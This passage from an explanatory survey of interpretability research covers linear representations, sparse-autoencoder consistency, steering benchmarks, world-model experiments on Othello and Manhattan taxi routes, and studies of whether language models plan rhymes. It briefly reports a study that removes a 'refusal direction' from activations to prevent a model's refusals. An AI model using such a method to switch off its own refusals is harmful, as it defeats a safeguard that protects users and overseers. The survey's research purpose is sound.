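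If all the word pairs for a concept differ along one direction, that direction is also a linear probe for which word of a pair the model will output. This connects the subspace version to the measurement version.

Intervening on a concept usually requires a different vector from the one used to read it. Suppose γ(queen) − γ(king) is (1, 0) and γ(King) − γ(king), the difference made by a capital letter, is (0.8, 1). Adding (1, 0) to λ raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by 1, but also raises the log odds of "King" over "king" by 0.8. Adding (1, −0.8) still raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by 1 and leaves those of "King" over "king" unchanged. The direction for reading the concept and the direction for changing only that concept are again 39 degrees apart.

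Park and colleagues make the reading and steering directions coincide by changing the inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors that determines lengths and angles. Their "causal inner product" makes two concepts perpendicular whenever they can vary independently, as sex and capitalisation do in "king", "queen", "King" and "Queen". It has the form uᵀMv for some matrix M, and they prove that multiplying the reading direction by M gives the steering direction. In the two-dimensional example, M is the inverse of the matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere, and it turns (1, 0) into a multiple of (1, −0.8).

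This allows studies with different tests to check one another. If Ruth estimates a direction from word pairs, the theorem tells Ines which vector to add to the activations. If adding it doesn't change the output as predicted, either Ruth's estimate is wrong or one of the assumptions is. There are several:

- The concept has two values, and pairs of single words differ only in that concept.
- The differences between the words in these pairs really do share a direction.
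- For each concept, enough others can vary independently of it to fill the whole space. In a model whose vectors have 4,096 entries, that means 4,095 others.
- Among words drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of independent concepts are uncorrelated. Park and colleagues use this to estimate M as the inverse covariance of the output vectors, but other choices would also satisfy their conditions, and they have no principle for preferring this one.
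- The vectors come from the final layer.

They tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. For 26 of them, word pairs lined up with a direction estimated from the other pairs much better than random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. A direction estimated from French and Spanish word pairs also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, but the male–female direction didn't. In the steering test, which started from the phrase "Long live the", adding the vector computed from male–female pairs made "queen" replace "king" as the most likely next word but barely changed the odds of "King" over "king".

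Park and colleagues also found that most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under their inner product, but this is weaker evidence than the steering results. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't occur under the theory. Such a widespread pattern wouldn't explain why a vector changes one concept without changing another.

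The theorem applies to a probe built from word pairs, which can differ from a trained probe. If French text in the training data were mostly about men, a trained probe could use signs of maleness as evidence of French, while a probe built from word pairs would not have this problem.

Many concepts also fall outside the theorem. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that no pairs of single words differ only in truthfulness, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) raises a similar problem for the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al., 2025) extends the framework to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal", and tests over 900 of them.

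### Angles that depend on the coordinates

Without an inner product that theory supports, we may learn little about the network from the angle between a probe and a mean difference. In the example with an angle of 39 degrees, suppose someone multiplies the first activation by 10 and divides the later weights that read it by 10. The network computes the same outputs, but the mean difference is now (10, 0) and the best probe points along (1, −8), so the angle between them is 83 degrees. Someone could instead replace the first activation h₁ with (h₁ − 0.8h₂)/0.6, where h₂ is the second activation, and adjust the later weights to keep the outputs the same. The two activations are then uncorrelated within each class, and the angle is zero.

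Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, treat a mean difference and a probe as different kinds of mathematical object. A mean difference is a displacement in the space of activations, and a probe is a function on that space. A change of coordinates affects them differently, although a computer stores both as lists of equal length. They therefore propose that researchers can compare two claims directly only if both claims are about the same kind of object and the same changes of coordinates count as irrelevant for both. Otherwise, researchers need an explicit rule for converting one object into the other. Without such a rule, both claims may be correct without supporting each other.

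Yao and colleagues use as one example a well-known study by Arditi and colleagues of how models refuse requests. Arditi and colleagues calculated a single mean difference, added it to activations to cause refusals, and removed its direction from activations to prevent them. The vector's length matters only for the addition. Both operations worked, and Arditi and colleagues reported the results as evidence for one "refusal direction". Yao and colleagues accept both results but argue that neither establishes the combined conclusion.

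Yao and colleagues accept the objection that a trained network's angles are facts about the network as it is, because nobody rescales it in this way. But they reply that such a fact may hold only for one training run, and that anyone who claims more should show that it recurs in other runs.

### Whether the same dictionary entries recur

With sparse autoencoders, repeated training can give different features even for the same network. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, define two dictionaries as equivalent if their entries match after reordering and rescaling. To measure how close two dictionaries come to this, they pair each entry a in one with an entry b in the other, choosing the pairing that gives the highest average of

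|a · b| / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

This quantity is 1 when two entries lie along the same line and 0 when they are perpendicular.

The experiments used several kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with 16,384 entries and trained three times on layer 8 of Pythia-160M. The average similarity between paired entries was about 0.80 for the TopK design, which allows a fixed number of entries to be active at once. It was 0.514 for rarely active entries and 0.964 for the most frequently active ones. A language model also rated the similarity of automatically written descriptions of the paired entries from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.28 for pairs with a similarity above 0.58, which made up 83% of the total, and 1.71 for the least similar pairs.

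Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the most consistent results for each design, so 0.80 is closer to the best available than to what a typical user would get. They contrast this figure with earlier work in which the overlap between runs was as low as 30%. The 30% figure is for a different design and measures overlap rather than average similarity, so we can't tell from the two figures how much consistency has improved.

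A theorem gives conditions under which a dictionary is unique apart from order and scale. Every activation must be an exact combination of at most k entries, different combinations must give different activations, and the data must cover enough combinations. For a dictionary of 16 entries with three active at a time, the version that Song and colleagues use requires 940,800 examples. For 16,384 entries, still with three active, it requires more than 10²⁴. The theorem helps explain why TopK might be more consistent, but it doesn't guarantee uniqueness for a real language model.

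Low consistency doesn't always mean the entries are wrong. Song and colleagues also generated artificial data from 80 known features and trained dictionaries with 160 entries. These matched the true features with a similarity of 0.95, but matched one another at only 0.77, because the spare entries differed from run to run. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that an entry that recurs may still have the wrong label.

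### Detecting a concept and steering by it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on the same 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in each of two Gemma-2 models. The concepts came from the labels of published sparse autoencoders. For detection, the benchmark measured how often a method scored a text with the concept higher than one without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall steering score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low.

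| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Dictionary entry with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary entry that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe detected concepts much better than the labelled entries did, but steered worse. Choosing dictionary entries by how well they detected a concept raised their detection score by 0.222 and slightly lowered their steering score. Which method ranks higher at "finding the concept" therefore depends on whether the test measures detection or steering.

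The mean difference and the probe were statistically tied on detection, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high on steering. Correlated noise, as in the two-number example, could explain this, though *AxBench* didn't test it. A classifier that only counted the words in each text, without using a network, scored 0.914 on detection, so a high detection score is poor evidence that the network computed the concept.

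The dictionary entries may have performed poorly partly because of their labels, which Wu and colleagues say often describe particular words and miss broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled entries from the same family of autoencoders, using posts that people had tagged on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. With the new labels, steering scored close to what *AxBench* reported for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning, but still below prompting.

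Jørgensen and Hansen set aside entries that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept up to 50 of the best matches between entries and tags for each site and layer. Their results show that some entries in a dictionary steer well towards their labels. *AxBench* instead began with a list of concepts and measured how well a dictionary could steer towards each of them. A dictionary can do well on the first test and badly on the second, so Jørgensen and Hansen's results only partly rebut *AxBench*, as they themselves say.

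### Useful decompositions that are not unique

Because dictionaries change from run to run, some researchers claim only that the dictionaries are useful. If adding an entry reliably makes a model write about baseball, the entry is useful for that purpose even if another training run wouldn't have produced it. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly conclude that a feature can be useful for control even when the explanation of what it does inside the network is wrong.

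But a useful dictionary may still be incomplete. A safety researcher who finds no entry for deception can't conclude that the network doesn't represent deception, since another dictionary might contain one.

Song and colleagues answer that even a purely practical decomposition is more useful if its parts are stable, because researchers don't have to interpret them again after every run. But stability across runs matters less when everyone uses the same published dictionary. Jørgensen and Hansen could challenge *AxBench* because both studies used autoencoders from Gemma Scope, a public collection. Anyone can run more tests on the same entries. Two laboratories that each train their own dictionary must first show that their "baseball" entries match.

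## Experiments on networks trained in fully known worlds

Researchers who study language models can't look up the true state of the world that a text describes. But in board games and street maps, the rules determine the state after every move, so researchers can compute it and check the network against it. Researchers who still disagree about whether the network has a "world model" probably disagree about what the term requires.

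In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) gave networks lists of chess moves and asked for the complete position after each move, including details such as castling rights. A single wrong label out of 75 counted as a failure. They tested the networks on both human games and random legal ones, because human games repeat openings and patterns that a network could learn without learning the rules. Scores on human games largely levelled off at about 18 million parameters, but scores on random games of the same lengths still differed between network designs at about 43 million.

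Walker and Lyons trained their networks to report the position. In the studies below, researchers trained networks only to predict the next step, then looked for evidence that the networks tracked the state anyway.

### Reading an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves shows which squares hold discs, but finding their colours requires working through all the changes.

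Kenneth Li, who later led the work on the formal definition of "world model", started this line of research with *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). He and his colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of Othello moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares a player can choose. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 110,000 championship games. The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time after training on random games and 5.17% after training on championship games, compared with 93.29% before training.

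To test whether the network had memorised games, "Emergent World Representations" picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the random training set. The error rate rose only to 0.02%. This rules out memorised sequences as the explanation, but not other shortcuts.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives each probe's error rate at its best layer. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

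| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe did not do well on the untrained network, so it could not work out the board from just any jumble of information about the moves. The linear probe did only slightly better on the trained network than on the untrained one, and Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

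They also tested whether the network used the board. They ran it on an unfinished game and adjusted its activations in small steps until the probe's output changed for one square. Then they let the network finish its computation and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board had N legal moves, they took the network's N most likely moves and counted as errors the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The average was 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it. For positions that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorised the right moves for those positions, because they never occurred in training.

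### "Mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white"

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same trained network using different labels. Their probes classified each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly at its best layer. When they reran linear probes with the old labels, the best result was 75.0%.

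Some arithmetic explains the difference. Let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is to move. Let s be 1 for a disc belonging to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. The disc is black when st = 1 and white when st = −1. If the activations contain s, a linear probe can recover "mine" or "yours" directly. But no linear function of s and t equals their product, just as no linear function can compute whether exactly one of two switches is on. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, which would explain its success with the old labels.

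The object and the type of probe stayed the same, and only the property that the probe had to predict changed. In the later definition by Li and colleagues, this property corresponds to φ₁, the function that turns the full state of the world into the simplified model M. With linear readouts, the network fails if M uses the labels "black" and "white" but passes if M uses "mine" and "yours". With nonlinear readouts, it passes in both cases. The original measurements were correct, but it was an error to infer from one set of labels that the representation itself was nonlinear.

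A researcher who chooses labels after studying the activations might try thousands of sets and find one that fits by luck. Nanda and colleagues reduced this risk by testing their probes on 1,000 new games. They also repeated the 2022 study's intervention with the same set-up and the same way of counting errors, but simply added the probe's direction at every layer instead of adjusting the activations gradually. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with the original method. When they added the "empty" direction to erase a disc, errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

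Their random-network baseline is less useful. Linear probes on an untrained network scored 34% to 37%, well below the 61.8% achieved by guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game. Li and colleagues' linear probes on an untrained network got more than 70% of squares right, but with the old labels, so the two baselines aren't comparable.

Nanda and colleagues show that whether a representation counts as "linear" depends on how a researcher describes the world. Suppose a neuron's activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it represents squared distance, the quantity used in Newton's law of gravitation, linearly.

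### Local rules and shortcuts

The network's representation of the board doesn't fully explain its predictions. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which the probes got all 64 squares right with the first layer at which the network's most likely moves were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes all legal at an earlier layer than the one where the board was correct, and this became more common as the game went on. Late in the game a simpler rule may be enough, because more of the remaining empty squares are legal moves. But when the researchers altered the represented board in late positions, the predictions still changed to match, with errors falling from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to use both the board and shortcuts.

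The network may also compute the board without any general version of the rules. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis that described the network's method as a "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. For example, one rule might apply only when a player has just moved to C3, D3 holds an opponent's disc and E3 holds one of the player's own. It would record that D3 has changed colour. Enough of these rules would give the right board almost every time. The analysis couldn't rule out that the network also contains a single compact method.

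How the network computes the board doesn't affect whether it meets the internal definition, which requires only that the board be readable and used. Someone who reserves "world model" for a compact set of rules can accept all the Othello measurements and still reject the label. The disagreement is also partly factual, because a collection of local rules should fail on rare arrangements that none of them covers.

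Other networks have produced similar results. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and reported accuracy of up to 99% on a measure they call unsupervised grounding. They also found that the models had learned similar features of the board. The study extends the 2022 result but doesn't exactly replicate it, because it uses a different measure.

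### Two sets of rules in one network

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) asked what happens when the same moves produce different boards under different rules. They define a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generated the data, and they reuse the "mine" and "yours" labels and the vector additions. They trained networks on equal mixtures of two games, chosen from ordinary Othello and three variants. In the first variant, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. In the second, a move removes trapped discs from the board, and the starting position and the rule for legal moves are also different. The third has ordinary rules but scrambles the tokens for the squares.

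In a network trained on ordinary Othello and the removal game, probes for the two games had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67. But adding the ordinary game's probe directions changed the network's representation of the board in the removal game almost as effectively as adding the removal game's own directions. For the ordinary and scrambled games, the similarity was about 0.03, no better than chance. Rotating one set of directions to align with the other raised the similarity to 0.98, while the same procedure gave 0.68 for random directions. A researcher who compared only the original directions would conclude that the network had two unrelated representations of the board.

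Many openings are legal both in ordinary Othello and in the variant that flips only the outermost discs, but lead to different boards in the two games. For these openings, Chawla and colleagues traced the choice between games to a small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers. They measured the share of probability that went to ordinary Othello's moves, counting only moves legal in exactly one of the two games. Steering the circuit in one direction raised this share from 0.48 to 0.68, and steering it in the other lowered it to 0.01. Steering a similar component outside the circuit had no effect.

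Disabling the circuit only reduced the probability on legal moves from 99.9% to 96.4%, but the probability on moves that were legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%. Someone who checked only whether moves were legal could easily have missed the damage, because the two games usually allow the same moves.

Whether a board is readable also depends on which games the researcher samples. Probes recovered the removal game's board well on typical removal games. On sequences that fit both games, they recovered it with only about 67% accuracy, compared with about 99% for the ordinary board. Chawla and colleagues expect about 19 out of 20 million random sequences from the removal game to still be legal in ordinary Othello by move 10. The experiments cover only pairs of games and one network design, so they don't show how a network would handle hundreds of conflicting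 sets of rules.

### A definition that ignores activations

In 2024, Vafa, Chen and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, proposed a definition that depends only on what a network generates. They describe the world as a finite automaton, which consists of a finite list of states, a starting state and a rule that gives the next state after each permitted move. For a state q, let L(q) be all the sequences of moves that are possible from there. For a sequence s that leads to q, let Lₘ(s) be all the continuations that the model can generate after s. The model recovers the world if

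Lₘ(s) = L(q) for every state q and every sequence s that leads to it

In practice, a model "can generate" a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above a threshold, usually 1%.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model satisfies this definition if it always allows exactly the right next moves. But a model that is almost always right about the next move may be far from satisfying it. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until every column is full. A program that picks a column at random, without any information about the board, still makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full.

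Longer continuations can reveal that a model has confused two states, even when its predictions of the next move are correct. For example, a robot can move left (L) or right (R) in a corridor of three rooms, numbered from left to right. A model that treats rooms 1 and 2 alike will correctly allow R from either. But RR is possible only from room 1, because from room 2 the second step would hit the wall. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that, for any two states in an automaton with no redundant states, some continuation is valid from one but not the other.

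Vafa and colleagues turn this into two tests. For compression, they take two sequences that lead to the same state, such as RL and RRLL from room 1, and check whether the model allows the same continuations after both. They sample up to 30 continuations, and one mismatch counts as a failure. For distinction, they take sequences that lead to different states and compare the continuations that separate them in the model with those that separate them in the world. Precision is the share of the model's separating continuations that are correct, and recall is the share of the world's separating continuations that the model reproduces.

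### Taxi routes and detours

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks trained on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route listed a starting point, a destination and a series of compass directions. They trained one network on the shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, a second on the shortest routes after randomly changing street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks. In the detour test, they gave each turn a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal turn and checked whether the network still completed a valid route.

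| | Shortest routes | Routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next turn | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Location readable by a linear probe | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes with 10% detours | 8% | 3% | 100% |

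The first network learned to find shortest routes and did so 97% of the time. Its low recall is partly a result of that task. Shortest routes leave out most indirect turns, so a network that imitated them perfectly would give many legal continuations almost no probability and fail the test. The detour results show that this can matter in practice, since a driver who misses a turn may need directions the network can't give.

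The random-walk network is harder to judge. It failed the compression test for half the states, but still completed 97% of routes when half the turns were detours. At a threshold of 0.01%, it scored 0.79 on compression, 1.00 on precision and 0.97 on recall, which is fairly close to passing all three. At 0.0001%, compression rose to 0.99 but recall fell to 0.11. Vafa and colleagues conclude that every network was incoherent at every threshold they tried, but how incoherent this one appears depends on the threshold the researcher chooses.

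A street map reconstructed from the network's routes contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. A map reconstructed from correct routes, with random errors added at the network's error rate, looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's mistakes were not just random slips.

Vafa and colleagues also tested the two Othello networks from 2022. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on precision and 1.00 on recall, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. With 10% random detours, 97% of the first network's games remained legal, compared with 5% of the second's. Vafa and colleagues say the two networks performed similarly on the earlier measures. But the 2022 study had already reported far more illegal predictions from the championship network, and its probe error of 9.4% means about six wrong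 squares per board. Some of the apparent conflict between the two kinds of test comes from treating 90.6% probe accuracy as a pass.

### Planets and new tasks

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues proposed a second behavioural definition. They argue that a network with a world model should rely on it when learning a new task from a few examples. They test this by training the network further on many small artificial tasks whose answers depend only on the true state, then checking whether it gives similar answers for inputs in similar states and different answers for those in different states.

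Their main example is a transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. In Newton's physics, masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine what happens next. But after further training on simple functions of these quantities, the network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

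The researchers also trained it to predict the force on each planet, then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions of the force's strength. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. For five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The search found Newton's law when they applied it to a simpler program that received the true state.

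This comparison is somewhat unfair. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so a network given only the orbit can't infer the full strength of the force, whereas the simpler program received the mass. But the network also failed in two tests that largely avoid this problem. In one, the researchers rescaled the forces in each orbit of our own solar system to a maximum of 1, which removes the effect of the planet's mass. In the other, they simulated pairs of bodies with more similar masses, which can be inferred from the bodies' motions.

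*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the failure to how the network received its input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. Before training, the vectors for neighbouring intervals were as unrelated as those for distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe could recover a coordinate from these vectors with an R² of only about 0.86, and a network needs accurate positions to calculate distances or forces.

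Liu and colleagues therefore trained new networks on simpler simulations with continuous coordinates, adding noise to past positions so that errors wouldn't build up. They varied how many past positions the network could see and measured what linear probes could read:

| Positions visible | R² for force | R² for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

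The researchers call the first network Newtonian, because it appears to calculate forces, and the second Keplerian, because it appears to fit an ellipse to the path so far. The Keplerian network made more accurate predictions over long periods.

The result doesn't contradict the 2025 finding, because Liu and colleagues tested whether force was readable and not whether the network would use it on new tasks. A high score for force may also follow from the prediction task. Over a short time step Δt, acceleration is approximately

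(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt²

A network that receives the last two positions and predicts the next one therefore has almost all the information a linear probe needs to read the components of the force. The "emergent" condition in the formal definition is meant to exclude similarly trivial cases.

Vafa and colleagues also ran their new-task test on Othello, using a 12-layer transformer they had trained on 20 million games. It scored 0.703 for giving the same answer when different move sequences led to the same board, and 0.624 for telling different boards apart. A network that learned the same tasks from scratch scored 0.708 and 0.843, so training on Othello had not helped. Their explanation is that networks tend to group together boards with the same legal moves, which is enough to predict the next move.

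The 2022 network had done almost perfectly on the 2024 tests. This doesn't conflict with the 2025 result, which came from a different network. But even a single network could pass one year's test and fail the other's, because the two "behavioural" definitions measure different abilities. The 2024 tests concern the moves a network generates in Othello, while the 2025 test concerns how it learns tasks that may have nothing to do with legal moves.

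### Internal and behavioural definitions compared

| System | Internal test | Behavioural tests of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete lookup table for tic-tac-toe | Fails | Passes |
| Othello network trained on random games | Board readable and used | Passes |
| Othello network trained on championship games | Board readable with 9.4% error | Fails |
| Taxi network trained on shortest routes | Location readable 91% of the time | Fails |

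Li and colleagues designed their definition to exclude cases like the lookup table, and they contrast their approach with that of Vafa and colleagues. They argue that debates about world models are about how systems work, and that the most important question is often whether good performance will continue outside the test data. Researchers can also use an internal test to find where to intervene, while a failed compression test shows that something is wrong but not where.

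Vafa and colleagues reply that the internals of large networks are hard to understand and may not reflect how a network behaves on new data. Several descriptions of the state may be readable from the same activations, and probing doesn't show which one the network uses. They also point out that a probe's score changed when the Othello labels changed from "black" to "mine". A behavioural test checks only whether two sequences lead to the same state, and the answer is the same under either set of labels.

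Interventions answer the objection about use, at least for Othello. For the taxi networks, Vafa and colleagues report only that a probe could read the location, so those networks passed the weaker half of the internal test. The objection about labels is stronger, but behavioural tests also require choices, such as the probability threshold and the sample of continuations. Both approaches require a researcher to specify the world first, and Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of their method.

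An experiment could connect the two. It would start with two orders of moves that lead to the same board but after which the championship network allows different continuations. Only the activations that encode the board would be patched from one run into the other. If the continuations then match, the network had represented the same board differently in the two runs. If they still differ, some other information in the activations must be affecting the moves.

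### From small worlds to large language models

The Othello experiments show that training a network only to predict the next move can produce a representation of the board that the network uses. They don't show how often this happens in language models. In random Othello games, the network only has to predict which moves are legal, and that depends entirely on the board. A language model must predict recipes, arguments and computer code, and the state of any one small world may help with only a tiny share of that text.

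The training data also make these worlds unusual. The networks that did best on the 2024 tests had learned from random games and random walks, whereas most text, like a championship game, comes from people with goals. Random data may force a network to track the state because they contain fewer patterns to copy. But the random sets were also larger, with 20 million Othello games compared with about 110,000 championship games, and 91 million walks compared with 2.9 million shortest routes. Size can't be the whole explanation for the taxi results, because the network trained on 31 million routes with traffic did about as badly as the one trained on 2.9 million shortest routes. Separating the two explanations for Othello would require training networks on equal numbers of random and expert games.

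Negative results need similar care. The planetary network's failure is weak evidence about transformers in general if a different way of encoding positions changes what the network learns.

Ordinary text has no agreed list of states and no rule for which continuations are possible, so researchers can instead give a language model a small artificial world where both are known. Vafa and colleagues did this in 2024 with a puzzle about three people in three seats. Each statement, such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1", rules out some of the six arrangements. GPT-4 answered every fully specified puzzle correctly. But it scored only 0.21 on compression, because it often judged the same further statement possible after one set of clues but impossible after another that left the same arrangements. The highest compression score among the eight models tested was 0.53. All eight date from 2024 or earlier,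 and newer models may do better. The researchers questioned the models only through prompts, so they couldn't tell whether a model had lost track of the seating or had tracked it correctly and answered badly.

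## Six studies of whether language models plan their rhymes

A rhyming couplet lets researchers test whether a language model plans without describing a whole world. The first line determines which sound the second should end on, and a program can check the rhyme against a pronouncing dictionary. Researchers call it improvisation if the model chooses the rhyming word only when it reaches the end of the second line, and planning if it chooses a rhyme earlier and writes towards it.

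Between March 2025 and September 2026, six studies tested which language models plan their rhymes. Their conclusions range from universal planning to improvisation. The researchers tested different models with different tools, and they also used "planning" to mean different things: choosing a particular word, choosing only a sound, or preparing the whole line for the rhyme.

### The original claim about Claude 3.5 Haiku

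In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by the company. They gave it a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that it had improvised.

They looked inside the model with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It learns to reproduce what certain parts of the network output, using a few entries at a time from a dictionary of 30 million. They then worked backwards from the word "rabbit" to the entries that had contributed to it. Entries for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. (A line break is a token like any other, so it has its own activations.)

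To find out where these entries mattered, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green", one token position at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" there also changed the middle of the line, which now led up to "habit". When they added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote of "the path of a lone white rabbit".

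The 70% success rate is evidence that an added plan can control the line, but it doesn't measure how often the model makes such plans itself. Lindsey and colleagues found transcoder entries for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. They couldn't tell whether the model had improvised the others or the transcoder had missed the plan. The rule for counting a line as a success is also slightly unclear, because one of the printed successes ends in "hare" when the added word was "rabbit".

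Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on the same model, because its weights aren't public. The later researchers therefore had to use other models, and most also changed the tools and the definition of planning.

### Planning a word, a sound or a whole line

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the claim into two criteria for an entry in a sparse autoencoder. Let d be the direction in which the entry changes the activations, and γ(y) the model's output vector for the word y. The entry encodes a future word y if

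d · γ(y) is among the K highest values for any word in the vocabulary

The entry has "precursor influence" if, for some strength α, subtracting αd at an earlier position changes the next word, changes at least one word between that position and y, and removes y from the output. A model is planning if a single entry meets both criteria.

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, which produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No entry met both criteria. Some entries responded to sounds such as "et" and others to words of compulsion such as "must", while the entries for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. The researchers concluded that Gemma had improvised.

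Their test detected planning in 13 of 60 programming tasks, so it can detect planning in this model. In one task, the model originally wrote a comma, but it closed a bracket instead when they suppressed an entry for a "1" that it would need later. But their conclusion about rhyme is based on one couplet. If Gemma planned half of its couplets, a test on one couplet would miss the planning half the time. The first criterion also requires a plan for a particular word, so a model that had chosen only a sound would probably fail.

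In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) allow a plan to specify a sound. They define forward planning as creating an early representation of some property of a later word, and backward planning as using that representation to generate the words in between. Planning succeeds if the representation helps to produce the later word and the words in between make that word more likely.

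They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "light". To steer a model from one family to another, they used the average difference between the two families' activations at the end of first lines, with 85 lines for each family and a steering strength of 1.5. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. For example, after a line ending in "a bird's wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "light".

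This result alone doesn't distinguish planning from improvisation, because a model that improvises also has to use the first line when it reaches the rhyme. If steering makes "wing" resemble "light", that model will also rhyme with "light". The evidence for planning has to come from the words before the rhyme.

Maar and colleagues tested those words by regeneration. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete what was left. In one example, the model is given only "And stood for years, enduring every" and may answer "trick", which rhymes with "brick", the last word of the deleted first line. In every model, the regenerated word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance. When lines had been steered toward a new rhyme family, the regenerated words belonged to that family at similar rates. Maar and colleagues concluded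 that even models with 1 billion parameters plan their rhymes.

Subject matter could explain part of this. A line that follows one about light may well be about evening, which makes "night" a likely ending whether or not the model planned a rhyme. The steered lines partly rule out this explanation, because the first line stayed the same. But a vector averaged over lines that end in "light" and "night" may represent their subject as well as their sound.

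Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter condition for backward planning. A representation must cause the model to output a particular word or concept beyond the next token, and must also cause it to write a context that "licenses" that word. They reject definitions that require only that a probe can predict future words, because a probe could also predict the output of a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and such a program needs no plan.

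Hanna and Ameisen studied five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with up to 14 billion parameters. At the end of a couplet's first line, they reversed the entries for its rhyme sound and added those from a different couplet at seven times their normal strength. The two largest models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. They counted this as forward planning because the largest model rhymes only about 60% of the time without steering.

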